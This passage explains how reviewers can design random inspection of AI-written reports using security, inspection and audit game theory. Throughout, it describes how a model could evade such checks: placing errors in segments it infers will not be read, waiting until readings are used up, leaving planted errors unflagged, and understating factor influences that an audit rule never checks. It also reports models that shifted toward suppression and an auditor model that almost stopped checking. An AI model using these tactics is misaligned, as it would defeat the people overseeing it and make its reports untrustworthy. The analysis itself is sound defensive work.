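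*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) models an attacker who can learn whether one target is protected. In its example, a defender can guard two of four targets. Without a leak, she does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which gives her an expected payoff of 0. If she always guards either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, an attacker who learns whether target 1 is guarded can work out the whole assignment, and her expected payoff falls to −4/3. If she instead randomizes over all six possible pairs, keeping each target's probability the same, it falls only to −8/9.

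The defender's best response to this leak is to always guard target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there, and to assign the other guard at random to one of the remaining three targets. This gives her a payoff of −1/3. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the status of segment 1 will leak can read that segment every time.

Xu and colleagues also ran simulations, using payoffs from the Los Angeles airport and randomly generated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. A leak from one target caused a large loss even when the defender responded optimally. In the random games, the optimal strategy lost only about half as much as the conventional method, which ignored leaks. With the airport payoffs, it lost about 65% as much.

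The conventional method in those tests was "comb sampling". It stacks the targets into as many columns as there are guards, with each target's height equal to its chance of protection, and then picks the target at the same random height in every column. With 40 segments and a 20% chance each, every column holds five segments and the method picks the same position in each, which is the every-fifth rule.

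One practical remedy is to shuffle the targets before each comb-sampling draw. Another is maximum-entropy sampling, which keeps each target's chance of protection fixed and otherwise makes the assignment as random as possible. In the simulations, both were almost as good as the optimal strategy when any target might leak. When only five known targets could leak, a strategy designed for those five did better than either.

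When every segment of a report is equally likely to be inspected, both remedies reduce to uniform random inspection. Shuffling 40 segments and taking every fifth one makes every set of 8 equally likely, and so does maximizing entropy. The more complicated algorithms matter only when the segments' chances differ or when some combinations are impossible, as when an air marshal's flights have to form a round trip.

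Patrols are a harder case because a guard's position in the morning limits where he can be in the afternoon. *The Curse of Correlation in Security Games and Principle of Max-Entropy* (Xu, Tambe and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two rangers, four areas of a park and three possible patrol plans. A poacher who watches a single area in the morning can always find an unprotected area in the afternoon. Xu and colleagues measure how much the morning's observation reveals by how far, on average, it shifts each area's chance of protection in the afternoon, summed over the four areas. Maximum-entropy sampling reduces that sum from 1.31 to 0.17 without changing any area's overall chance of protection.

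They also prove that when the defender uses all her resources, watching any target whose protection is uncertain always reveals something about the others. In the 40-segment report, this unavoidable leakage accounts for the drop from 20% to 18%.

Some schedules are much easier to work out from a partial view than others. In simulated air marshal schedules for 100 flights, the conventional algorithm used an average of 53 different assignments, while maximum-entropy sampling produced 99,997 different ones in 100,000 draws. In patrol simulations with nine areas, maximum-entropy patrols did nearly as well as they would have without a leak, even when the attacker could watch six areas at the start. Conventional patrols did worse as the attacker watched more areas.

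That last result doesn't apply when the reviewer draws segments only once. The attacker watched at the start and struck at the end, after the patrols had moved, so an area he saw empty might have a guard later. But a segment left out of a single draw stays out, so a model that learned the status of six segments would almost certainly find one that won't be checked.

Xu and colleagues also compared maximum-entropy sampling with a strategy optimized for a particular leak. The optimized strategy did better only when the defender knew exactly which target was leaking. Maximum-entropy sampling did better when she was wrong about the target or when the attacker had tricked her into believing in a nonexistent leak. All of this evidence comes from simulated attackers in games with made-up or estimated payoffs, so the sizes of the losses don't transfer to AI models. But a reviewer will rarely know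 what a model has found out about the checks, which is a good reason to prefer a uniform draw to one built around a suspected leak.

### Leaks through revision

When a reviewer comments on the segments she read, she reveals which ones were secretly drawn for inspection. Suppose she reads 8 segments of a draft and sends comments, and the model returns a revision with a new error. If she accepts the revision without reading further, she can't catch the error wherever it is, because she has read only the old text.

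She might instead reread the same 8 segments to check that the model made the corrections. If she commented on all 8, the model avoids them all and the odds are zero. If she commented on only 3, and the other 5 can't be inferred from those comments, the model avoids the 3 and the odds are 5/37, or 14%.

If the reviewer reads 8 of the 32 segments she hasn't seen yet, each of the 32 has a 25% chance of being checked, but the model can put its error in a segment she has already read. It needs only a single comment on segment 12 to infer that she won't read that segment again. To prevent this, she also has to compare the two versions and check every change to the segments she read before. The model then has to put its error in one of the 32 unread segments, and the odds that she reads it rise to 25%.

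If the second round uses a fresh uniform draw from all 40 segments, it has a 20% chance of catching an error, whatever the model learned from the first round. Having had a first round doesn't improve those odds for an error that first appears in the revision, because only the second round can find it. Two such rounds would have a 36% chance of catching an error that was there from the start and stayed in place.

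The model can also get feedback while it is still writing. Suppose the reviewer picks 8 of 40 segments uniformly at random in advance and reads each one as soon as the model finishes it, and the model can see when she does. If she has read 6 by the end of segment 20, she will read only 2 of the last 20, so the chance that she reads the next one has fallen from 20% to 10%. It seems the model could gain by waiting for a moment like this.

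Waiting doesn't help if the model has to include exactly one error and can't change earlier segments. At any point, the remaining readings are equally likely to fall on any of the remaining segments, so the next segment is exactly as risky as the last one in the report. Any plan for choosing where to put the error therefore has the same overall risk as always waiting for segment 40, which is 20%. A model that waits for a low-risk moment will sometimes get one, but sometimes the risk will rise instead.

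The result changes if the model is free to leave the error out. It can then wait until the reviewer has used all 8 readings and add an error only when there is no chance that she will read it. She uses all 8 before the last segment 80% of the time. Giving each segment a separate 20% chance of being read prevents this, because the model can't use past readings to predict future ones. Neither rule helps if the model can go back and insert an error into a segment that the reviewer has passed over for good.

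## Inspection games and Stackelberg audit models

So far, we have mostly assumed that the model has an error to hide and chooses only where to put it. If it can also leave the error out, it has to weigh what it gains when the reviewer misses the error against what it loses when she finds it. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain from breaking a rule. The theory shows when random checks are enough to deter errors, and why the reviewer does better by committing in advance to a rule for choosing what to check. It also helps her divide her time when some errors would do more harm than others.

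### When an error pays

Let b be the model's gain if the reviewer misses an error, c its loss if she catches it, and d the detection odds. Leaving the error out gains and loses nothing. Making it is worth (1 − d) × b − d × c on average, which is above zero when

d < b / (b + c)

If 8 of 40 segments are drawn at random and the reader catches every error in them, the detection probability d is 20%. The loss from a caught error must then be more than four times the gain from an uncaught one for an error to have negative expected value.

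The required loss rises quickly as d falls. If the reviewer notices only 70% of the errors she reads, d is 14% and the loss has to exceed 6.1 times the gain. If the model can find out whether she will read one segment of its choice, d is 3.6% and the loss has to be about 27 times the gain. Against a reviewer who always reads the first 8 segments, d is zero and no loss is large enough.

The penalty needed also depends on whether she penalizes each error or the whole report once. Packing five errors into one segment gains the model 5b with probability 80%, so a single penalty has to exceed 20b to deter it. If she imposes a penalty c for every error she finds, any c above 4b is again enough.

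### Why the reviewer gains by committing

Suppose a report has one segment, which the reviewer either reads or skips. Reading it takes her an hour. A missed error takes up 10 hours of her time later, and an error she catches takes up 4 hours, including the reading. The model gains 1 from a missed error and loses 4 from a caught one.

| | Model leaves the error out | Model makes the error |
|---|---|---|
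| She reads | She loses 1, model gets 0 | She loses 4, model loses 4 |
| She skips | She loses 0, model gets 0 | She loses 10, model gains 1 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the model never made errors, she would stop reading. The model would then start making them, she would go back to reading, and the model would stop again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomize, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent:

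1. She reads with probability p, where (1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 0. This gives p = 1/5.
2. The model makes the error with probability q. Reading costs her 1 + 3q hours on average and skipping costs her 10q, so q = 1/7, or about 14%.

Her expected loss is then 10/7, or about 1.43 hours, and the model's expected gain is zero.

Now suppose she commits to reading with probability 20% and tells the model. An error still gains the model nothing on average, so it has no reason to make one. If it leaves the error out, her expected loss is 0.2 hours, six sevenths less than before, even though she reads just as often.

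Commitment helps because it keeps the reader from stopping once she expects the model to comply. Without it, full compliance can't last, because she would gain nothing from reading and would stop.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Michael Maschler applied the idea to inspection in 1966. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) explains that the inspector can commit by letting a "roulette wheel" or similar device decide, with a probability that the other side can verify. The inspector is also the natural side to go first, because the inspected side is obliged to follow the rules and can't openly announce a plan to break them. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) also treat this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection in *Inspection games*, a survey covering arms control, accounting and environmental monitoring.

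At exactly 20%, the model gets the same expected payoff whether or not it complies. Von Stengel argues that it would still comply, because otherwise the inspector could commit to a slightly higher probability and make compliance strictly better. A reviewer can read 21% of the time, which takes her another hundredth of an hour.

The argument holds only if the model is told the rule and predicts that the reviewer will follow it. If she privately decides to read 20% of the time but the model predicts 10%, it will predict a gain from making an error and make one. The same happens if she announces 20% but the model has learned that she skips readings when she is busy. Published dice rolls, which Aslam and colleagues suggested for election audits, help with both problems.

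Commitment deters errors less well when the model can see the reviewer use up her readings. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has a few inspections to use over a longer series of periods, a problem that Melvin Dresher posed in 1962 for arms control. Suppose a reviewer has one reading for four segments, which the model writes in order. The model sees when she uses the reading, gains 1 from a missed error and loses 1 from a caught one. Under her best rule, she reads each of the first three segments with probability 20% and the last with probability 40%. If she commits to this rule, the model never makes an error while she still has the reading. But 60% of the time she uses it before the last segment, and the model then makes an error in a later segment.

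She still gains from committing. If a caught error is half as bad for her as a missed one, her expected loss is 0.6 times the loss from a missed error with commitment and 0.86 times without. She can avoid the problem altogether by drawing segments only after the model has finished the report.

### Where to read when some errors do more harm

Suppose a report has four segments, and an undetected error would do 10 units of harm in the first, 6 in the second, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth. The reviewer can read only one segment, but she catches any error in it and prevents all of its harm. Suppose also, as the worst case, that the model wants to do as much harm as possible and loses nothing if she catches its error. If she reads each segment with probability 25%, the model puts its error in the first, where the expected harm is 75% of 10, or 7.5.

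She can do better by equalizing the expected harm across segments. If she reads segment i with probability pᵢ, an error there does expected harm (1 − pᵢ) × hᵢ, where hᵢ is the harm it does if she misses it. As long as one segment has a higher expected harm than the others, she can lower her worst case by moving some probability to it.

1. Suppose she reads only the first two segments, with probabilities 62.5% and 37.5%. An error in either then does expected harm of 3.75, but an error in the third segment, which she never reads, does 4.
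2. She therefore moves a little probability to the third segment until all three figures are equal. That happens at about 61.3%, 35.5% and 3.2%, where each expected harm is (3 − 1) / (1/10 + 1/6 + 1/4), or 3.87.
3. An error in the fourth segment can't do more than 2, so she leaves that segment unread.

This roughly halves the worst expected harm, from 7.5 to 3.87. (When all the harms are equal, the same method gives uniform random inspection.)

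However, the calculation depends on her estimates of the harms. Suppose an error in the fourth segment would actually do harm of 9, and the model estimates this correctly. It puts the error there, she never reads that segment, and she loses 9, which is worse than under uniform inspection. Her estimates can easily be wrong, for instance if the main conclusion turns out to depend on a figure in an appendix.

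As a precaution, she can assign a share of her readings, called a floor, at random regardless of what she expects. If she uses a fifth of her budget for a uniform floor, she reads the fourth segment with probability 5%, and the expected harm there falls only to 8.55.

| Inspection rule | Worst expected harm if her ratings are right | Worst expected harm if the fourth segment's harm is 9 |
|---|---|---|
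| Uniform, 25% each | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Equalized to her ratings | 3.87 | 9 |
| Equalized, with a fifth of the budget uniform | 4.60 | 8.55 |

For a single report, this floor adds 0.73 to her loss when her ratings are right and reduces it by 0.45 when they are wrong in this way. It therefore lowers her expected loss only if she thinks there is more than a 62% chance that she has misjudged the segment.

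A floor is easier to justify over many reports. If the model keeps putting errors in the fourth segment, a reviewer with this floor finds one after 20 reports on average and can correct her ratings. Rating the segment correctly would reduce her worst expected harm to 5.29. Without a floor, she never reads the segment, so she doesn't discover her mistake.

### Punishment levels and specialist readers

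The four-segment example fixes the penalty at zero. In an audit game, the auditor also chooses how severely to punish violations. Blocki, Christin and colleagues developed this model in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* for organizations such as hospitals and banks, whose employees may misuse confidential records. The auditor's payoff falls in proportion to the punishment level, whether or not she catches anyone, because the organization must keep replacements available for people it suspends or fires, and heavy punishments can make employees fearful.

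To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the reviewer wants to deter a single error in a 40-segment report, and each unit of punishment (measured in multiples of the model's gain) is as much of a burden to her as 1.6 readings. Her total burden is lowest, at 14.4 readings, when she reads 8 segments and sets the punishment at 4. It rises to 18.4 if she reads 4 segments, which requires a punishment of 9, or 16 segments, which requires a punishment of 1.5.

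When targets differ, the auditor has to consider which one the attacker will choose. For a fixed punishment level, Blocki and colleagues suppose in turn that each target is the attacker's best choice. For each target, they find the inspection probabilities that give the auditor the highest payoff while making this true, and then they keep the best of these solutions. Choosing the punishment level as well is harder, because the auditor's payoff can have several peaks as the level rises, and a search that stops at one peak may miss the highest. They therefore try many levels at small intervals.

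They also add inspectors who can check only some of the targets, such as managers who audit only their own staff. Suppose eight people read one segment each, but only two of them can follow the mathematics in 20 of the 40 segments. The reading probabilities of those 20 segments can't add up to more than 2, so at least one has a 10% chance or less of being read, even though the average over the whole report is 20%. A model gains on average by putting its error there unless it expects the loss if the error is caught to be at least nine times the gain if it is missed, compared with four times at a 20% chance.

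Blocki and colleagues prove that limits of this kind are the only ones that constrain the auditor. If no group of targets needs more inspections than the inspectors qualified for it can supply, some random assignment of inspectors achieves the planned probabilities. A reviewer with specialist colleagues therefore benefits from counting how many of them can check each kind of segment. In this example, a third mathematician would raise the odds in the weakest segments to 15%, but a seventh generalist would not raise them.

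### Setting rates just above the threshold

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal who audits claims from many people. The principal could be a benefits agency checking whether applicants have less than $2,000 in assets. She commits to an audit rate for each kind of claim, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for her. The paper assumes that indifferent applicants do whatever hurts the principal most, whereas von Stengel assumes that an indifferent inspected party complies.

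Their numerical example has two types of applicant in equal numbers. A low claim pays 1 and a high claim pays 2. The penalty for a false high claim is 4, and each audit costs the principal 1. If she audits high claims with probability p, a low-type applicant gets 2 − 4p from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so the two are equal at p = 1/4. At that rate, all the low types may still lie, which leaves the principal with 0.25 per applicant. At any rate slightly above 1/4, everyone tells the truth and her payoff is close to 1.875 per applicant.

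The reviewer has no exact optimum here, because she can always get slightly closer to the threshold of 1/4. In practice she should leave a margin, since a tiny cut in audits at the threshold can undo most of what they achieve. She needs a wider margin if she isn't sure how much a model gains from an error, because then she doesn't know where the threshold is.

When several false claims are possible, the principal's best policy is to audit the more lucrative claims more often, so that every lie worth considering has nearly the same value to the liar. She can then leave one lie slightly more attractive than the rest, so that anyone who still lies chooses the one she planned for. A reviewer might apply this by covering the segment where errors would do the least harm slightly less well than the others.

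Das and colleagues also find that the principal gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of claims before she sets her audit rates, provided that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments and no single applicant is large enough to affect the pattern. The second condition is doubtful for AI, because one model may write every report a reviewer sees and could then change the whole pattern by itself.

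Finally, they find that a higher penalty never hurts a principal who can commit. If the penalty doubles, she can halve her audit rates, which saves money and leaves the applicants' incentives unchanged. This result depends on commitment, as the solver-auditor experiments below show.

### When it is better to announce the checks

In the example from Das and colleagues, a principal who can audit at most a quarter of the applicants can't rule out an equilibrium in which everyone claims the high payment. With a budget this small, spreading audits evenly may deter nobody.

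Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses an analogy with police and speeding drivers to argue that it can then be better to concentrate incentives and announce exactly what will be on the test. An earlier version of the paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), describes the opposite case, in which police are plentiful or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding. Keeping police locations secret then makes drivers obey the law everywhere.

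Suppose a model loses as much from a caught error as it gains from a missed one. By the deterrence condition, it then benefits from an error wherever the chance of a check is below 50%. If the reviewer secretly draws 8 of 40 segments at random, each has a 20% chance of being checked, so the model benefits from errors in all 40. If she announces which 8 she will read, the model keeps those clean and makes errors in the other 32. If the loss is more than four times the gain, a secret draw deters errors in all 40 segments, while announcing the draw still deters them in only 8.

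Between these extremes, she could announce a pool of 15 segments and secretly draw 8 of them to read. Each segment in the pool then has a 53% chance of being read, which is enough to deter errors in all of them. This protects 15 segments instead of 8 with the same amount of reading.

Lazear's argument works well for roads because a driver who slows down for 8 miles out of 40 is less dangerous than one who speeds the whole way. It works much less well against a model that can achieve its goal with a single error. Such a model can keep 8 or even 15 segments free of errors and still succeed, because the announcement reveals which segments won't be checked.

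Announcing can still help when the segments differ in importance, because it pushes the error toward less harmful places. In the four-segment example, a reviewer who announces that she will read the first segment moves the error to the second, where the harm is 6. That is less than the 7.5 under uniform random inspection, but more than the 3.87 she gets by equalizing and keeping the draw secret.

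The argument is also stronger for training than for deliberate concealment. Lazear recommends clearly defined tests for students who find learning hard, since they may otherwise learn very little. In the earlier training example, grading only the first 8 segments removed just one error in five. That would still be a gain if the alternative were a signal too weak to improve any part of the report.

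### When the auditor responds to rewards too

Other AI models now do much of the checking of AI output, and training shapes the checkers' behavior too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* as a game between a solver, which produces an answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to challenge it. Each side shifts toward whatever its training rewards, rather than committing to a strategy in advance.

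The solver gets a reward of r_A for an answer that passes the audit or isn't audited, and a lower reward of r_M if the auditor catches it misbehaving. Misbehaving also brings a benefit Ω, which represents the tendency of ordinary training to favor persuasive but wrong answers. The solver does better by misbehaving when the audit probability is below Ω / (r_A − r_M). This is the same condition as before, with Ω as the gain and r_A − r_M in place of b + c.

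The auditor gets r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_fp for a false alarm and pays r_audit for every audit. In the mixed equilibrium,

- the solver behaves well with probability (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)
- the auditor audits with probability Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Each probability again depends only on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the auditor gains 1 from a catch, loses 0.1 on each audit and loses nothing extra from a false alarm. The solver then misbehaves 10% of the time, the rate at which the expected gain from an audit equals the loss from performing it. If Ω is 1 and r_A − r_M is 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the difference to 10 halves the audit rate to 10%, and the solver still misbehaves 10% of the time.

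The larger penalty changes the solver's behavior only for a while. As the solver misbehaves less, the auditor finds less to catch and cuts back on audits, until the solver gains as much from misbehaving as it did before. Game theorists have known about this "paradox of penalties" for decades. According to Agarwal and colleagues, higher punishments do reduce inspection in laboratory experiments with people, but they also deter offenders more than the equilibrium predicts.

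The difference from Das and colleagues' result comes from commitment. A principal who commits to an audit rate also audits less when the penalty rises, but she chooses a rate that still deters. An auditor that only follows its rewards has no reason to stop reducing its audits at that rate.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that the mixed equilibrium isn't generally stable, so training may never settle there. They therefore change the rewards during training. They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, as solver and auditor. The solver either writes a Python program or declines the task. The auditor sees the program and either writes one test meant to expose a bug or stays silent. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It favors sets that have scored well but keeps trying those whose performance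 is still uncertain.

The score reflects what a person overseeing the training might want. A correct program that the auditor leaves alone scores 1, a caught error 0.5, a declined task 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

One of the three baselines trained the solver alone and rewarded it for passing tests. The other two trained both models but kept the rewards fixed, either at values of 0 and 1 or at the default set from which the researchers built the other seven. The "hallucination rate" is the share of all samples in which the solver attempts the task and gets it wrong.

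| Training method | Hallucination rate on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both, fixed 0-or-1 rewards | 60.8% |
| Both, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Agarwal and colleagues report the fall from 59.8% to 28.6% as a 52% reduction. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest tasks, the rate fell from 84% with the fixed 0-or-1 rewards to 56.75%, a 32% reduction.

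Much of the improvement came from declining tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards produced fewer correct programs overall and scored lower than the one trained with fixed 0-or-1 rewards. A solver can also reach a low hallucination rate just by declining most tasks. One trained alone, with a small reward for declining, declined 97.5% of held-out tasks and hallucinated on only 1%.

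The main solver was more selective than that and had learned something about when it was likely to be wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out tasks it would have declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% when they forced it to answer every task.

It is less clear that the gain came from adapting the rewards. Each method had a single training run, and the controller used the eight sets of rewards nearly evenly, between 8 and 11 times each in 80 rounds. By the end, it rated them almost equally. No baseline picked sets of rewards at random, so variety alone might have produced much of the gain.

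The run with fixed default rewards comes closest to showing an auditor that stops checking. Partway through training, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming common, which left it too little to gain from checking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the solver was still wrong in 59.8% of held-out samples at the end. The default rewards also made silence safe, since the auditor lost nothing by staying silent about a bad program but lost 0.15 for a test that failed to expose the bug and 2 for an invalid one.

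The auditor's silence then removed the solver's incentive to be careful. Under the default rewards, an uncaught wrong program earned 0.1, the same as declining, so the solver could attempt every task without risking a lower reward.

To prevent this kind of collapse, Agarwal and colleagues propose a hidden random review. Every answer the auditor flags goes to a judge, which could be a person or another trusted process. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a fixed probability. The random choice comes after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model sees it. If the judge finds an error the auditor missed, both models can lose reward, so an auditor that never flags anything can still be penalized.

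Such a review is a floor in the sense used above, but a low floor deters misbehavior only if penalties are large. Suppose the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers and never makes a mistake. If the auditor flags nothing, the difference between r_A and r_M has to exceed 20 times Ω to deter misbehavior. The reviewed answers also aren't a representative sample, since the judge sees every flagged one. An estimate of the overall error rate has to count each reviewed answer without a flag 20 times, which makes the estimate noisy. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the proposal, and their experiments concern whole programs, not the position of errors within them.

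### What being caught costs a model

The deterrence condition depends on the value of c, and it isn't obvious what c is for an AI model. During training, c has a fairly literal meaning. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model is "incentivized" toward a behavior only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. On this reading, b and c are differences in reward, and d is the chance that the graders catch the error during training.

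After training, the same model may keep its habits whatever its new reviewers do. A reviewer who reads twice as many segments will catch more errors, but she won't deter any unless someone uses her findings to train the model further or the model can reason about her checks.

For a model that does reason about them, c depends on its goals and the consequences it expects. If the reviewer only corrects the error, the model is no worse off than if it hadn't made it, so c is zero and the threshold b / (b + c) is 100%. The model then gains from an error unless the reviewer is certain to find it, so random checks still find errors but don't discourage them.

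A reviewer who reads the whole report after finding one error makes errors riskier for the model, but that alone doesn't deter them. A model with five errors in five segments loses all five if she finds any, but it keeps them all 31% of the time, and it would have gained nothing by making none. To deter it, she would have to take away something it values beyond the report, such as future tasks or access to tools. It is hard to know how much a particular model values these things, so she has better reason to trust her detection odds than a calculation that assumes a value for c.

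Large penalties also fall on accidental errors. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an uncaught wrong one, and 0 for declining, and the reviewer catches 20% of wrong answers. With a penalty of 4, a wrong answer is worth zero on average, so the model gains by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 19, a wrong answer is worth −3 on average, so answering is better than declining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A reviewer who reads few segments and compensates with a very large penalty will therefore get fewer deliberate errors, but also more blank segments where the model could have given a useful answer.

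## Inspection steered by the model's own report

So far, the reviewer has chosen segments without input from the model. In practice, she may start from the model's own report of which claims matter most or which ones it has low confidence in. This report-steered inspection can find far more accidental errors than a random draw, but it also lets the model influence which segments she leaves unread.

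### Why reviewers ask the model where to look

*Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) finds that a model's more confident answers are more likely to be correct, although its confidence doesn't match its accuracy exactly. *VERDI* (2026) applies this to AI judges, which check the work of other models. It calculates a confidence score from the reasoning a judge has already written and sends the least confident verdicts to a person. In three tests with GPT-5.4-mini, sending 18% to 23% of the verdicts to a person caught 71% to 88% of the errors. A random sample of that size would catch about a fifth of them.

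*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a model's verdicts to decide the order in which people review the annotations in two logic datasets. The annotations the model passes are reviewed last. They were the most accurate group for every combination of model, dataset and method, so this order makes sense for accidental errors.

But even an honest model's report can be a poor guide to its errors. In *PRAIB* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, most models almost always rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, while human reviewers used the whole scale. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) finds that models often fail to detect their own errors. A reviewer who reads only where the model reports doubt will miss those errors.

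Suppose a model flags 8 of its 40 segments as uncertain, and those 8 contain 80% of its accidental errors. A reviewer who reads only those 8 and notices every error in them catches 80% of the accidental errors. But a model that has deliberately placed an error can leave that segment unflagged, and the reviewer then has no chance of catching it. The model doesn't need leaked information about which segments will be checked, or a guess about the reviewer's habits, because its own flags determine what she reads.

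She can protect herself by setting a floor, a minimum number of segments to read at random. In the table, she first draws these from all 40 segments, then uses the rest of her 8 readings on flagged segments she hasn't already drawn.

| How she spends 8 readings | Accidental error | Error placed in an unflagged segment |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 on flagged segments | 80% | 0% |
| 2 at random, 6 on flagged segments | 65% | 5% |
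| 4 at random, 4 on flagged segments | 50% | 10% |
| All 8 at random | 20% | 20% |

Each reading she moves to the floor lowers the chance of catching an accidental error by 7.5 percentage points and raises the chance of catching a placed error by 2.5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely she thinks a placed error is and how much harm it would do.

### A game about which inputs mattered

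*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a model answers a question and then reports how much each part of the input, or factor, influenced its answer. A verifier can check only some of these claims.

In one example, a manager must choose between two candidates for a job that requires punctuality and strong qualifications. Candidate A is a 28-year-old White man with three years of experience who arrives on time. Candidate B is a 35-year-old Black woman with five years of experience who arrives five minutes late. The model picks Candidate A as more likely to be hired and rates the influence of five factors from 0 to 1.

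The verifier checks a factor by changing only that factor and seeing whether the answer changes. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" doesn't change the answer, so identity has an influence of 0. Removing the punctuality requirement changes the answer to Candidate B, so the job requirements have an influence of 1.

| Factor | Model's report | True influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.1 | 0 |
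| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 |

For each factor she checks, the model's penalty is the squared difference between the influence it reported and the influence measured. If she checked every factor, the penalty for this report would total 1.00, nearly all of it for overstating the influence of lateness and understating that of the wording.

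Each check takes several queries, so the verifier has a budget of k checks. A natural choice is the proportional audit rule, which makes the chance of checking a factor proportional to its reported influence:

chance of checking factor j = k × (report for j) / (sum of all reports)

These reports add up to 2 and she can make two checks, so she checks each factor with a probability equal to its report. She checks the job requirements with probability 90% and the wording with probability 30%, and she never checks the qualifications.

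### Why honest scoring isn't enough

A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gets the best expected score. The squared loss is proper as long as the report doesn't affect what the verifier checks. If a factor's true influence is Δ and she estimates it from n random replacements, a report of p has an expected loss, when she checks it, of

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

An honest report makes the first term zero. The second term is noise from estimating the influence with only a few replacements, and no report can reduce it. But under the proportional rule, a report of zero is never checked.

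Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time and the verifier tries three replacements for it. If the model honestly reports 0.5, it loses 0.083 on average each time she checks that report. It would lose 0.333 on average for reporting 0, but she never checks a report of 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty isn't the unique best response when at least two factors have influences strictly between 0 and 1.

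They also say that a rational model would report five zeros in the hiring example. This holds only if the model prefers reporting zeros when two reports score equally well. Every influence in that example is exactly 0 or 1, so there is no noise, and neither an honest report nor five zeros loses anything.

Under their version of the rule, a report of all zeros triggers no checks. The verifier could check at random whenever she gets such a report, but the model could then report 0.01 for identity, which has no influence, and 0 for everything else. She would use her whole budget on identity, and the model would lose almost nothing.

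Another possible remedy is a completeness bonus, which rewards the model for each factor that it reports and the verifier checks. This creates the opposite problem, because the model can gain by exaggerating. If a factor has no influence, reporting an influence of p earns the bonus minus p². With a bonus of 0.25, a false report of 0.3 earns 0.16 per check. In the hiring example, with the bonus that Zhang and colleagues use, the model maximizes its reward by rating identity and qualifications at about 0.39 each.

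Their solution is to spread a share α of the budget evenly over all m factors and allocate the rest in proportion to the reports:

chance of checking factor j = α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × (report for j) / (sum of all reports)

With a 10% floor and two checks, each of the five factors has at least a 4% chance of being checked. (The paper's example gives 0.1k, or 20%, which omits the division by m.) A report of five zeros now loses 0.08 on average, because the verifier sometimes checks the job requirements or the wording. An honest report still loses nothing, so it becomes the better choice.

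A floor of 10% of the budget isn't always enough. Suppose two of the five factors have an influence of 0.5, the others have none, and the verifier uses three replacements per check. Under the paper's formula, the floor must then exceed 45% of the budget for honest reporting to beat reporting all zeros. Using 30 replacements per check reduces the noise enough that an 8% floor works, but each check takes ten times as many queries.

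The theorem also compares honest reporting only with reporting all zeros. It doesn't rule out a report that is honest about some factors and understates others. Zhang and colleagues rely on simulations for such mixed reports.

### What an ideal agent and real models did

The simulations used 4,000 records from five models on four sets of questions, covering social bias, arithmetic, reading comprehension and common sense. For each record, a simulated agent searched for the report with the best expected score.

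| Audit rule | Factors suppressed to zero | Factors inflated | Factors reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Proportional with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Independent of the report | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a 10% floor, about 98% of reports were truthful. On a smaller sample, Zhang and colleagues got almost the same figure with each of three proper scoring rules.

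The 36.9% is a share of all factors, including those that had no influence. The agent seems to have suppressed nearly all the factors that did influence the answer. The bonus led it to inflate 63.1% of factors, exactly the share it had reported truthfully without the bonus. Those were probably the factors with no influence, so the true answer for them was zero.

The 10% floor may have worked so well because most of the measured influences were 0 or 1, as they are in all four of the paper's case studies. If so, many honest reports would have tied with staying silent under the proportional rule, and some of the suppression may have come from how the simulated agent broke ties.

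Zhang and colleagues then gave five commercial models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, a menu of possible reports, including the truthful report, one that suppressed everything and one that inflated everything. When the menu showed each option's expected reward, the models overwhelmingly chose suppression under the proportional rule and honesty under the report-independent one. But the prompt told them to pick the highest reward shown, so they only had to compare numbers.

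The models adapted much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, even though they were told, for the proportional rule, that factors rated 0 are "essentially never audited". This is evidence that these models don't readily exploit such a rule by themselves, at least when asked once.

In a third test, the models wrote their own reports over several rounds and saw their scores. They suppressed more factors under the proportional rule, and the difference was clearer in the two strongest models over 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the effect's direction, but not as proof that the models found the best strategy.

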